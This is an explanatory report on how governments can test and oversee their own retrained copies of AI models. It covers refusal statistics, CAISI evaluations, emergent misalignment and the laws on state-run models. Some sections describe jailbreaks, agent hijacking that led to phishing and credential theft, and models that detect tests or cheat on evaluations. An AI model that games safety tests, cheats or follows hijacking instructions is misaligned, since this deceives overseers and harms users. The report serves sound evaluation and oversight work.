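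| Dangerous capabilities | A hacking task on a practice network | It completes tasks that the original could not |

The ministry needs to measure wrongful refusals because a copy that refused everything would get a perfect score on forbidden requests. It also needs to run every test case in both languages. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so test results in one language can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another.

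The two models must also run under the same conditions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good guide to this. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models for the American government. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on CAISI's own servers, in the compressed number format that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. To rule out set-up mistakes, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. On mathematics tests, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores by 5–10%. A ministry that ran its copy with slightly different settings could easily mistake such a drop for damage from retraining.

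Filters can distort the comparison in the same way. If the ministry compares the vendor's public service with its own bare copy, it can't tell whether a drop in refusals comes from changed weights or missing filters. It should ask the vendor for a test of the original model with the filters off. Comparing those results with the bare copy's shows what happened to the safeguards within the model. To see how much protection users will have, the ministry can compare the vendor's full service with the copy running behind its own filters.

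Counting refusals alone can overstate how dangerous a model is, because a model may agree to help and then write something useless. CAISI measured both how often GLM-5.2 fully complied with harmful requests and how much relevant detail each answer contained. The second measure mattered when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, because they often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

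The panel should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because almost any score looks acceptable when a launch date is near. It should also withhold some test cases from the engineers who build the copy, so that they cannot train the model to pass them. The cases need to look like real work, since models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass and then fail in use, so the ministry should keep checking samples of real conversations after launch.

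### How big a gap counts

Suppose, in an invented example, that the ministry puts 500 forbidden requests to each model. The original refuses 98% and the copy 93%, a gap of 5 percentage points. Some of that gap could be luck in which requests the ministry happened to choose. The standard error measures how much luck to expect:

standard error = √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500 + 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.3 points

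A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. If the ministry repeated the test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval lies well above zero, so the copy almost certainly refuses fewer forbidden requests than the original. With a gap of five points, the copy answered 35 forbidden requests, 3.5 times as many as the original's 10.

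Because both models received the same requests, the ministry can also compare their responses to each one. If both models answered 8 of the requests, only the original answered another 2, and only the copy answered another 27, the formula for paired results narrows the interval to about 2.9 to 7.1 points. Someone should read the 27 requests that only the copy answered. If most of them are in the second language, for example, the engineers know where to start the repair.

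A perfect score needs just as much care. In another invented example, the copy faces 3,000 varied hostile requests and fails none. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even if a model refuses every hostile request in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of requests. After 3,000 requests without a failure, that is about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has 30, so even a perfect score would leave room for a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

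Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but reveals little about how the copy would answer a different question. The calculations also assume that the test cases resemble what the copy will face, but a determined attacker will look for requests that nobody tested. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. An overseer can reasonably ask the ministry to do the same.

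### What American tests of Chinese models found

CAISI has published some of the most detailed government comparisons of models from different developers. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

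CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American agents. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The American government had an interest in this result, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, a gap of 86 points is too large to be explained by a few favourable choices of question.

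The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. When an automated system kept adapting its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

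But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks where it worked as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks looked like ordinary technical work, unlike the malicious requests, which stated a harmful purpose. A ministry that tested only single questions would have missed this weakness, so a copy that will act as an agent needs to be tested as one.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. K3 was less skilled than the strongest American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

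Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model writes attacks on a browser component, while CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave the same model 21.4%. A ministry should therefore rerun the original alongside each new version of the copy instead of relying on an old score.

Unlike an acceptance test, CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared models with added filters to models without them. The American models had their developers' filters switched on, as they do for the public. The Chinese models had no added filters, which is how someone who hosts them would receive them. The comparison is fair for an agency choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it doesn't show which developer trained better refusals into its model's weights.

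### What a weaker score cannot explain

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain why K3 did worse at hacking. That is possible, given what American officials allege about Moonshot. But the test compared finished models from different companies. These models also differ in size, training data, computing power and how much their makers care about hacking, and any of these differences could produce the same gap.

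The same problem applies to safeguards. A model may refuse few dangerous requests because it learned from answers that contained few refusals, because its maker spent little on safety training, or because its maker decided that programmers need help with security work. To measure the effect of copying, a researcher would have to test the student model before and after it trained on the teacher's answers, with everything else unchanged. Outsiders can seldom do this with a company's model, but a ministry can do it with its own copy if it keeps the earlier version.

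Estimates of the gap between models depend on who measures it. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American estimate of eight months for V4 Pro. DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Both estimates may be honest, because different tests favour different models. The ministry therefore has a good reason not to let the contractor who built the copy choose the tests.

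The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report is a political document that compares Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, but its warning is sound and applies to any retrained model, wherever the model came from, as experiments on narrow training show.

### When narrow training changes everything else

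In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI in fields such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They trained a separate model on each set and gave it 44 test prompts, many of them harmless. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and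 the subtle ones caused slightly more. The correct answers did not cause it, so further training alone does not explain the misalignment.

Later experiments found large effects in open-weight models too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on bad career advice and got misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The rate was about as high when they trained it on only 5% of the bad examples, roughly 300, and no other data.

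The effect does not always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on harmful advice about money, sport or medicine, with ordinary conversations mixed in. Only one became clearly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the training set. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies across test questions, so a short test could miss it.

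The leading explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. When it then trains on bad advice, it can reduce its training errors by becoming slightly more like a villain in general, which also changes its answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

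The type of training data also seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. This suggests that the labour ministry should worry more about the question-and-answer sets it generates with another model than about the ordinary text it uses to teach the second language. If the other model gets benefit law wrong, thousands of confident wrong answers could enter the training set.

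A filter can catch some of this in advance. The one that Paulo and colleagues used separated good career advice from bad almost perfectly. But the bad advice was unsafe enough for a filter to recognise, and an outdated income limit would not be, so somebody who knows benefit law has to check samples of the answers. Removing only some of the bad examples may also achieve little. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random fifth of them, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed, and removing the most influential fifth lowered it only from 45% to 40%.

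These results mean that the acceptance test should not rely on refusals alone. The ministry should also ask the copy ordinary open questions, such as what to do when bored or how it would run the country, and have people or another model check the answers for malice. If the ministry holds the weights of both versions, it can also compare their internal activity, which a customer using an API cannot do. Wang and colleagues sometimes saw the toxic pattern grow before their test questions showed any misalignment.

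Any smaller model that the ministry trains on the copy's answers needs its own test, because subliminal learning can pass on misalignment too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a student model that became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

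### Safeguards that last better

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests ways to limit the damage ordinary fine-tuning can do to a model's refusals and other safeguards, but none prevents it entirely.

The easiest way to reduce misalignment from training is to mix general conversations into the training set, as in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Paulo and colleagues cite Xiao and Aranguri, who found that filtering realistic training sets also reduces misalignment. They also cite Kaczér and colleagues, who tested several methods that act during training, including mixing in selected safe examples. None of these methods fully prevented broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

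A repair afterwards can work surprisingly well, but it can also fix one problem and leave another. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, the misalignment no longer showed up in their tests. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, researchers adjusted the misaligned model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose well above the original model's, yet it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. The ministry should therefore rerun the whole test after a repair, including the parts that the copy had passed.

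Filtering the original training data, as the Apertus team did, is probably the longest-lasting safeguard, but only the developer that pretrains the model can do it. A ministry that adapts another developer's model should ask what that developer left out of the training data and, all else being equal, should prefer a base model whose developer gives a good answer.

Tests like CAISI's measure how the model responds to people who can only send it messages. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who hosts the weights can also change them. With a government copy, the government's own staff and contractors could do this. Even a perfect refusal rate would not protect against them, so the short access list and the filters outside the weights remain necessary.

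### Testing a copy that is meant to refuse less

Some agencies want a copy that refuses less than the original, and a simple comparison would mark every intended change as a failure. The agency can avoid this by listing the intended changes before anyone retrains the model. It then divides the cases into requests that the copy should now answer, requests that it should still refuse, and ordinary questions where nothing should change. These are invented results for a version of the labour ministry's copy meant for fraud investigators:

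| Cases | Original | Copy | What the ministry should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions about how benefit fraud works | Refuses 60% | Refuses 4% | The intended change worked |
| 500 requests that are still forbidden | Refuses 98% | Refuses 97% | The difference could easily be chance |
| 440 answers to ordinary open questions | None malicious | 13 malicious | Something unintended happened, so the copy should not launch |

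The most informative test questions are close to the boundary between what the copy should now answer and what it should still refuse. For each question it should now answer, the ministry can write a similar one that it should still refuse. For example, the copy should tell an investigator which details give away a forged payslip, but it should refuse to produce a forgery that would pass inspection. If it now does both, the retraining taught it to stop refusing rather than to follow the new rule.

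OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model can refuse far fewer harmful requests without becoming generally malicious. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse such requests. It scored 7% for misalignment, and the bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas. They could still be very serious, and included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A benefits office talks to many people in distress, so it should test such subjects separately, even if it never meant to change how the model handles them.

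Training such a copy further may carry extra risk. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this version of GPT-4o on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in reasoning models, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned. An agency that plans to use reinforcement learning on a copy that already refuses less should test it at several points during training as well as at the end.

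If the agency cannot tell whether an odd result was intended, it can train a control version by the same amount and on the same subjects, but without the examples meant to reduce refusals. A fault that appears in both versions must have a cause other than those examples.

### Repeating the test

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page on the successor to GLM-5.2, shows how much can change between two versions. Both use the same base model, and all the gains came from further training. Yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai wrote that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

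The new version also broke instructions during tests by the outside evaluator Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). An agency that had approved GLM-5.2 and then simply installed the update would not have known that the model on its network was now much better at hacking.

The labour ministry should rerun the full test after any change to the weights, and run a shorter one when it changes a filter, the standing instructions or the number format, since any of these can alter the results. It should also repeat the hijacking tests before connecting the copy to email or the payment system, because a hostile instruction could then do much more harm even though the weights are unchanged. It should keep a core of identical cases so that scores stay comparable over time, and replace some of the others in case they have leaked.

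### Who should test a classified copy

Secrecy makes it harder to find a suitable tester. The developer knows the model best, but its staff may lack clearance, and the company wants to keep its customer. The agency knows what the copy is for, but it has usually promised the tool to someone. The best candidate is a separate government institute. CAISI has shown that such an institute can test a model on its own servers without the developer's help. NIST says that CAISI will also support evaluation when the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, buys models for its USAi platform.

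Much of the testing does not have to be secret. An institute can check an identical copy on an unclassified network for refusals, general hacking skill and misbehaviour on ordinary questions. The agency then has to prove that it installed the same version, which it can do by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Only tests that would reveal a real mission, such as checking how the copy handles an intelligence report, have to stay on the classified network.

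For those cases, the testers should be cleared people from outside the project who report to an inspector general or the national auditor. The developer's cleared staff can help them understand a strange answer but should not grade the results. The contract has to guarantee the testers enough access. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the way it hosted the model limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of cyber tests. On an isolated network, the testers also need approval to run their own software. Approval may take months, so they should apply when the agency orders the model.

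A small country may have nobody who is both cleared and skilled enough. It could ask an ally's institute to run the unclassified part, much as Britain and the United States worked together on K3. One or two of its own officials could learn by taking part, then run the secret cases at home.

Overseers who never see the secret test cases can still receive a useful summary that doesn't reveal any mission. It should state which version the testers examined, how many cases of each kind they used, how the original model and the copy scored, who graded the answers, and which failures the agency chose to accept. If an agency refuses to share even the number of cases, it probably ran only a few.

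## The law and oversight that apply to a state's copy

An acceptance test protects people only if someone is required to run it and act on the result. Most laws on advanced AI bind the companies that develop and sell models. Governments usually write separate rules for their own use of AI, and these tend to exempt national security. A model that a defence ministry builds or alters for itself can therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

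### American rules for agencies

The main rules for American civilian agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" an agency. The memo therefore covers a model whether the agency bought it, fine-tuned it or trained it from scratch.

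The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like jobs and public services. The agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

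An American agency in the labour ministry's position would have to follow these rules if its copy largely decided who received benefits. It would also have to reassess the copy after a "significant modification", which includes any change that makes earlier evaluations misleading and would probably include retraining in a second language.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

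M-25-21 also directs agencies to share custom-built models, including their weights, with the rest of the government unless security, a contract or another listed reason prevents it. Sharing saves money but creates more copies of the first agency's copy. The second agency would receive the weights and perhaps the first agency's impact assessment, which covers a different use.

The memo does not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by what they do. They include classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. An AI tool that ranks applicants for office jobs at the Pentagon should therefore have to meet the high-impact rules. The public would have trouble finding out about it, though, because the Pentagon does not have to list its AI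 uses in the annual inventory. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the high-impact rules. OMB's companion memo on buying AI has the same exemption for national security systems, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

### The rules for national security

The current framework for these exempt systems is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It covers government copies, since it allows agencies to customise commercial models, or build their own, where a commercial product is unsuitable. It requires all the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech.

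Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The isolated copies of Claude already met this requirement. On connected systems, the requirement could delay a developer's urgent safety fixes unless the agency approves that kind of fix in advance.

NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and its guidance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights, whereas the old framework prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps for doing so. EPIC is a privacy group that has long opposed government surveillance, but its criticism fits the text, which leaves most of the detail to later documents. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious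 AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 more favourably, as part of a turn towards caution after models evaded their guardrails and Mythos showed how well AI could find flaws in software.

Which of them is right depends largely on those later documents. A governance policy for national security systems was due within 90 days, by 3 September, and standard testing methods were due within 120 days. The policy is supposed to match OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". If its drafters took that seriously, a secret copy would need something like an impact assessment and an independent review, but they could also decide that very little of the civilian memo was appropriate. There is also a classified annex, so the public text doesn't contain all the rules.

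The Pentagon has had a separate policy for autonomous weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers the design and use of these weapons, whoever made the AI inside them. With some exceptions, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in the field. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, and replacing its AI model might well be such a change.

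The directive applies only to weapon systems, however, and most government copies are not weapons. It does not cover a chatbot on GenAI.mil, and it excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber tools, such as an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network. It also sets no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NSPM-11 ordered a revision by early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

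### American rules for developers

Two states regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. California passed its law in September 2025 (California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025)), and New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Both laws rely mainly on transparency. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

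The RAISE Act and SB 53 are unlikely to bind a government that makes its own copy. The RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*), and SB 53 uses similar wording. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government unless a law indicates otherwise. A U.S. state also can't regulate the federal government's operations without Congress's consent.

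The California and New York laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That test makes little sense for a ministry. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

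An agency can still benefit from these laws, because the developer's published reports will describe the original model. A version that the developer tunes for a classified network may never be available in New York, so the agency should not assume that a public report covers it.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. It calls for a classified process to measure how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which ones are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence and makes no provision for testing models that the government builds or alters.

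In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA is a sensible choice to test them because it knows attack methods that it cannot share with companies. But it also uses such models itself, as it did with Mythos Preview, and a future user may be more interested in what a model can do than in what it refuses. Since the classified tests measure hacking ability, a good result would be little evidence of how well a model advises people on benefits or whether it would help with surveillance.

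The companies made further promises on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

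Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges cover how each company runs itself, and there is no equivalent for agencies. An agency that hosts one of these companies' models could include in its contract a right to see the auditor's findings, but it would still need its own auditor for the copy.

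### A defence bill that would cover government models

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, comes closer to a law on government copies. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and military AI to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them and keep records of how they select targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These duties depend on who uses the system, so they would apply even if the military had trained the model itself.

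The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not bar the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than some rival Democratic proposals. It would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. Both chambers still had to agree on a final text.

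| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover a model the government runs? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies, with exemptions for intelligence | Yes, including one the agency built, unless it is part of a national security system |
| NSPM-11 | Defence, intelligence and other national security agencies | Yes, but mostly in broad terms |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Only inside a weapon system |
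| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Almost certainly not |
| June 2026 order on testing | Agencies; developers take part voluntarily | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No |
| Senate committee's defence bill | The Pentagon | Yes, for autonomous weapons and military AI, if Congress enacts it |

### The European Union's exclusion for defence

The EU's AI Act treats public bodies much more like companies. It defines a provider as anyone, including a public authority, who develops an AI system or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it themselves. If the labour ministry were in the EU, it could therefore be the provider of its own copy.

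The EU AI Act classes many systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, so a ministry would need to check the current date. Each member state also decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a government could exempt itself from fines.

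None of this applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor that runs such a system for an army. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters also considered international law better suited to regulating military AI.

The exclusion ends when a civilian body reuses the model. If an army builds a system to summarise intercepted messages and lends it to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the system comes under the act, even if the loan is temporary. The police must then make sure it complies, which could be hard if the army won't release the training records. Before accepting such a system, a civilian body should insist on technical documents that its staff and regulators have clearance to read.

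Governments may be tempted to call more of their work national security so that it falls under the AI Act's exclusion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The AI Act's exclusion has its own wording, so the ruling doesn't settle every case, but a regulator or claimant could cite it when challenging a government's use of the exclusion.

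### When altering a model makes a ministry its provider

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Qwen or Apertus, from a system that someone builds with it for a particular use. A ministry that alters a model can take on duties for the model or the system.

A system's legal treatment depends mainly on its use. Anyone who turns a general chatbot into a tool for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little they changed the weights. So does anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk.

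For the model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 look at computing. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original:

threshold = original training computing ÷ 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the training and summarising its data, cover only the modification. But the act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk", and the new provider of such a model must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

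Very few public bodies will come near the threshold. Singapore trained Qwen3-32B on a further 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 100 billion, or 1.9 × 10²², operations by the rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus. A third of the original training compute is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so Singapore used less than 1% of the compute that would have made it the provider. If the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other.

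The guideline is simple and spares small teams from documenting a model they did not make, but it is a poor measure of danger. The kind of narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so a ministry could badly damage a model's safeguards and stay far below the threshold. The duties for high-risk systems would cover some of these cases, but only where the act lists the use as high-risk.

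### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI law. Government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, with exemptions for national security. Data protection law applies to the personal data departments use. The Ministry of Defence has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers both the AI it develops and the AI it buys. Outsiders cannot enforce the directive because it is internal policy. Britain has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which applies mainly to public authorities. The convention excludes national defence and lets countries exempt national security.

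China's 2023 rules on generative AI may not apply to an agency's internal model, but guidelines from October 2025 address government use. They advise agencies to treat large models as assistants to officials, check their answers and keep state secrets out of unclassified models. China's personal data law also covers state bodies, but when one breaks it, a higher authority usually orders it to correct the violation. The Central Military Commission makes the rules for military data.

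### One defence model under both systems

Take an invented defence ministry that downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, which the developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The ministry fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of military text and puts it on a classified network, where officers use it to summarise intelligence reports. The fine-tuning takes:

6 × 100 billion × 10 billion = 6 × 10²¹ operations

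If the Pentagon holds the copy, the laws on developers, the testing order and the accord do not apply to it. M-25-21 does not apply either, because the model is part of a classified system. NSPM-11 does apply, so the Pentagon must test the model and be able to control it, under whatever detailed policy is then in force. Directive 3000.09 does not cover summaries.

The AI Act does not apply to an EU country's defence ministry while its use of the model is exclusively military. Even if the Act did apply, the fine-tuning would not make the ministry a model provider, because it used less than 0.1% of the compute threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 17 trillion tokens, more than the whole training set for Apertus.

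A year later, the personnel office wants an unclassified version to rank applicants for civilian jobs. In the United States, this use should count as high-impact AI under M-25-21, and the Pentagon would have to test the system, assess its impact and, where appropriate, offer applicants an appeal. In the EU, ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, and recruiting office staff is hard to describe as an exclusively military purpose. The ministry would then be the provider of that version. In both places, the hiring version faces more detailed public rules than the version that summarises military intelligence.

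Finally, the army connects the original model to an armed drone that can select and attack targets by itself. Directive 3000.09 would require senior American officials to approve the weapon twice. The AI Act would still not apply, but EU countries are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to review whether new weapons are lawful. That review considers the law of war but doesn't cover whether the fine-tuning weakened the model's other safeguards, so the ministry would test those only if it chose to.

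### Who can look inside

Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within, have broad legal access to records and often hold the necessary clearances. They are probably the best placed to examine a secret copy. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must then be told. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated no one.

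Legislatures control funding and can call officials to testify. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. But usually only a few committees are briefed on secret systems, and their members can't discuss what they heard with outside experts. The committees also rely on being notified, but when an agency grants a contractor an exception under NSPM-11, it has to notify two of the president's advisers, not Congress. A better approach is a provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, that would require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver of Directive 3000.09, with its reasons and, if necessary, a classified annex.

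Courts can order a government to stop, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Both June directives state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. Someone wrongly flagged by a secret model may never find out, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The government can also ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a case.

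Anthropic could sue over Claude because it stood to lose a contract. When a state builds its own model, no company has a contract at stake, so a dispute over the model's safeguards may never reach a court.

Public auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain, are independent of the agencies they examine. They can check whether an agency ran its tests, recorded its waivers and fixed the faults it found. Intelligence agencies have often resisted such audits, and few auditors could judge whether the tests were any good.

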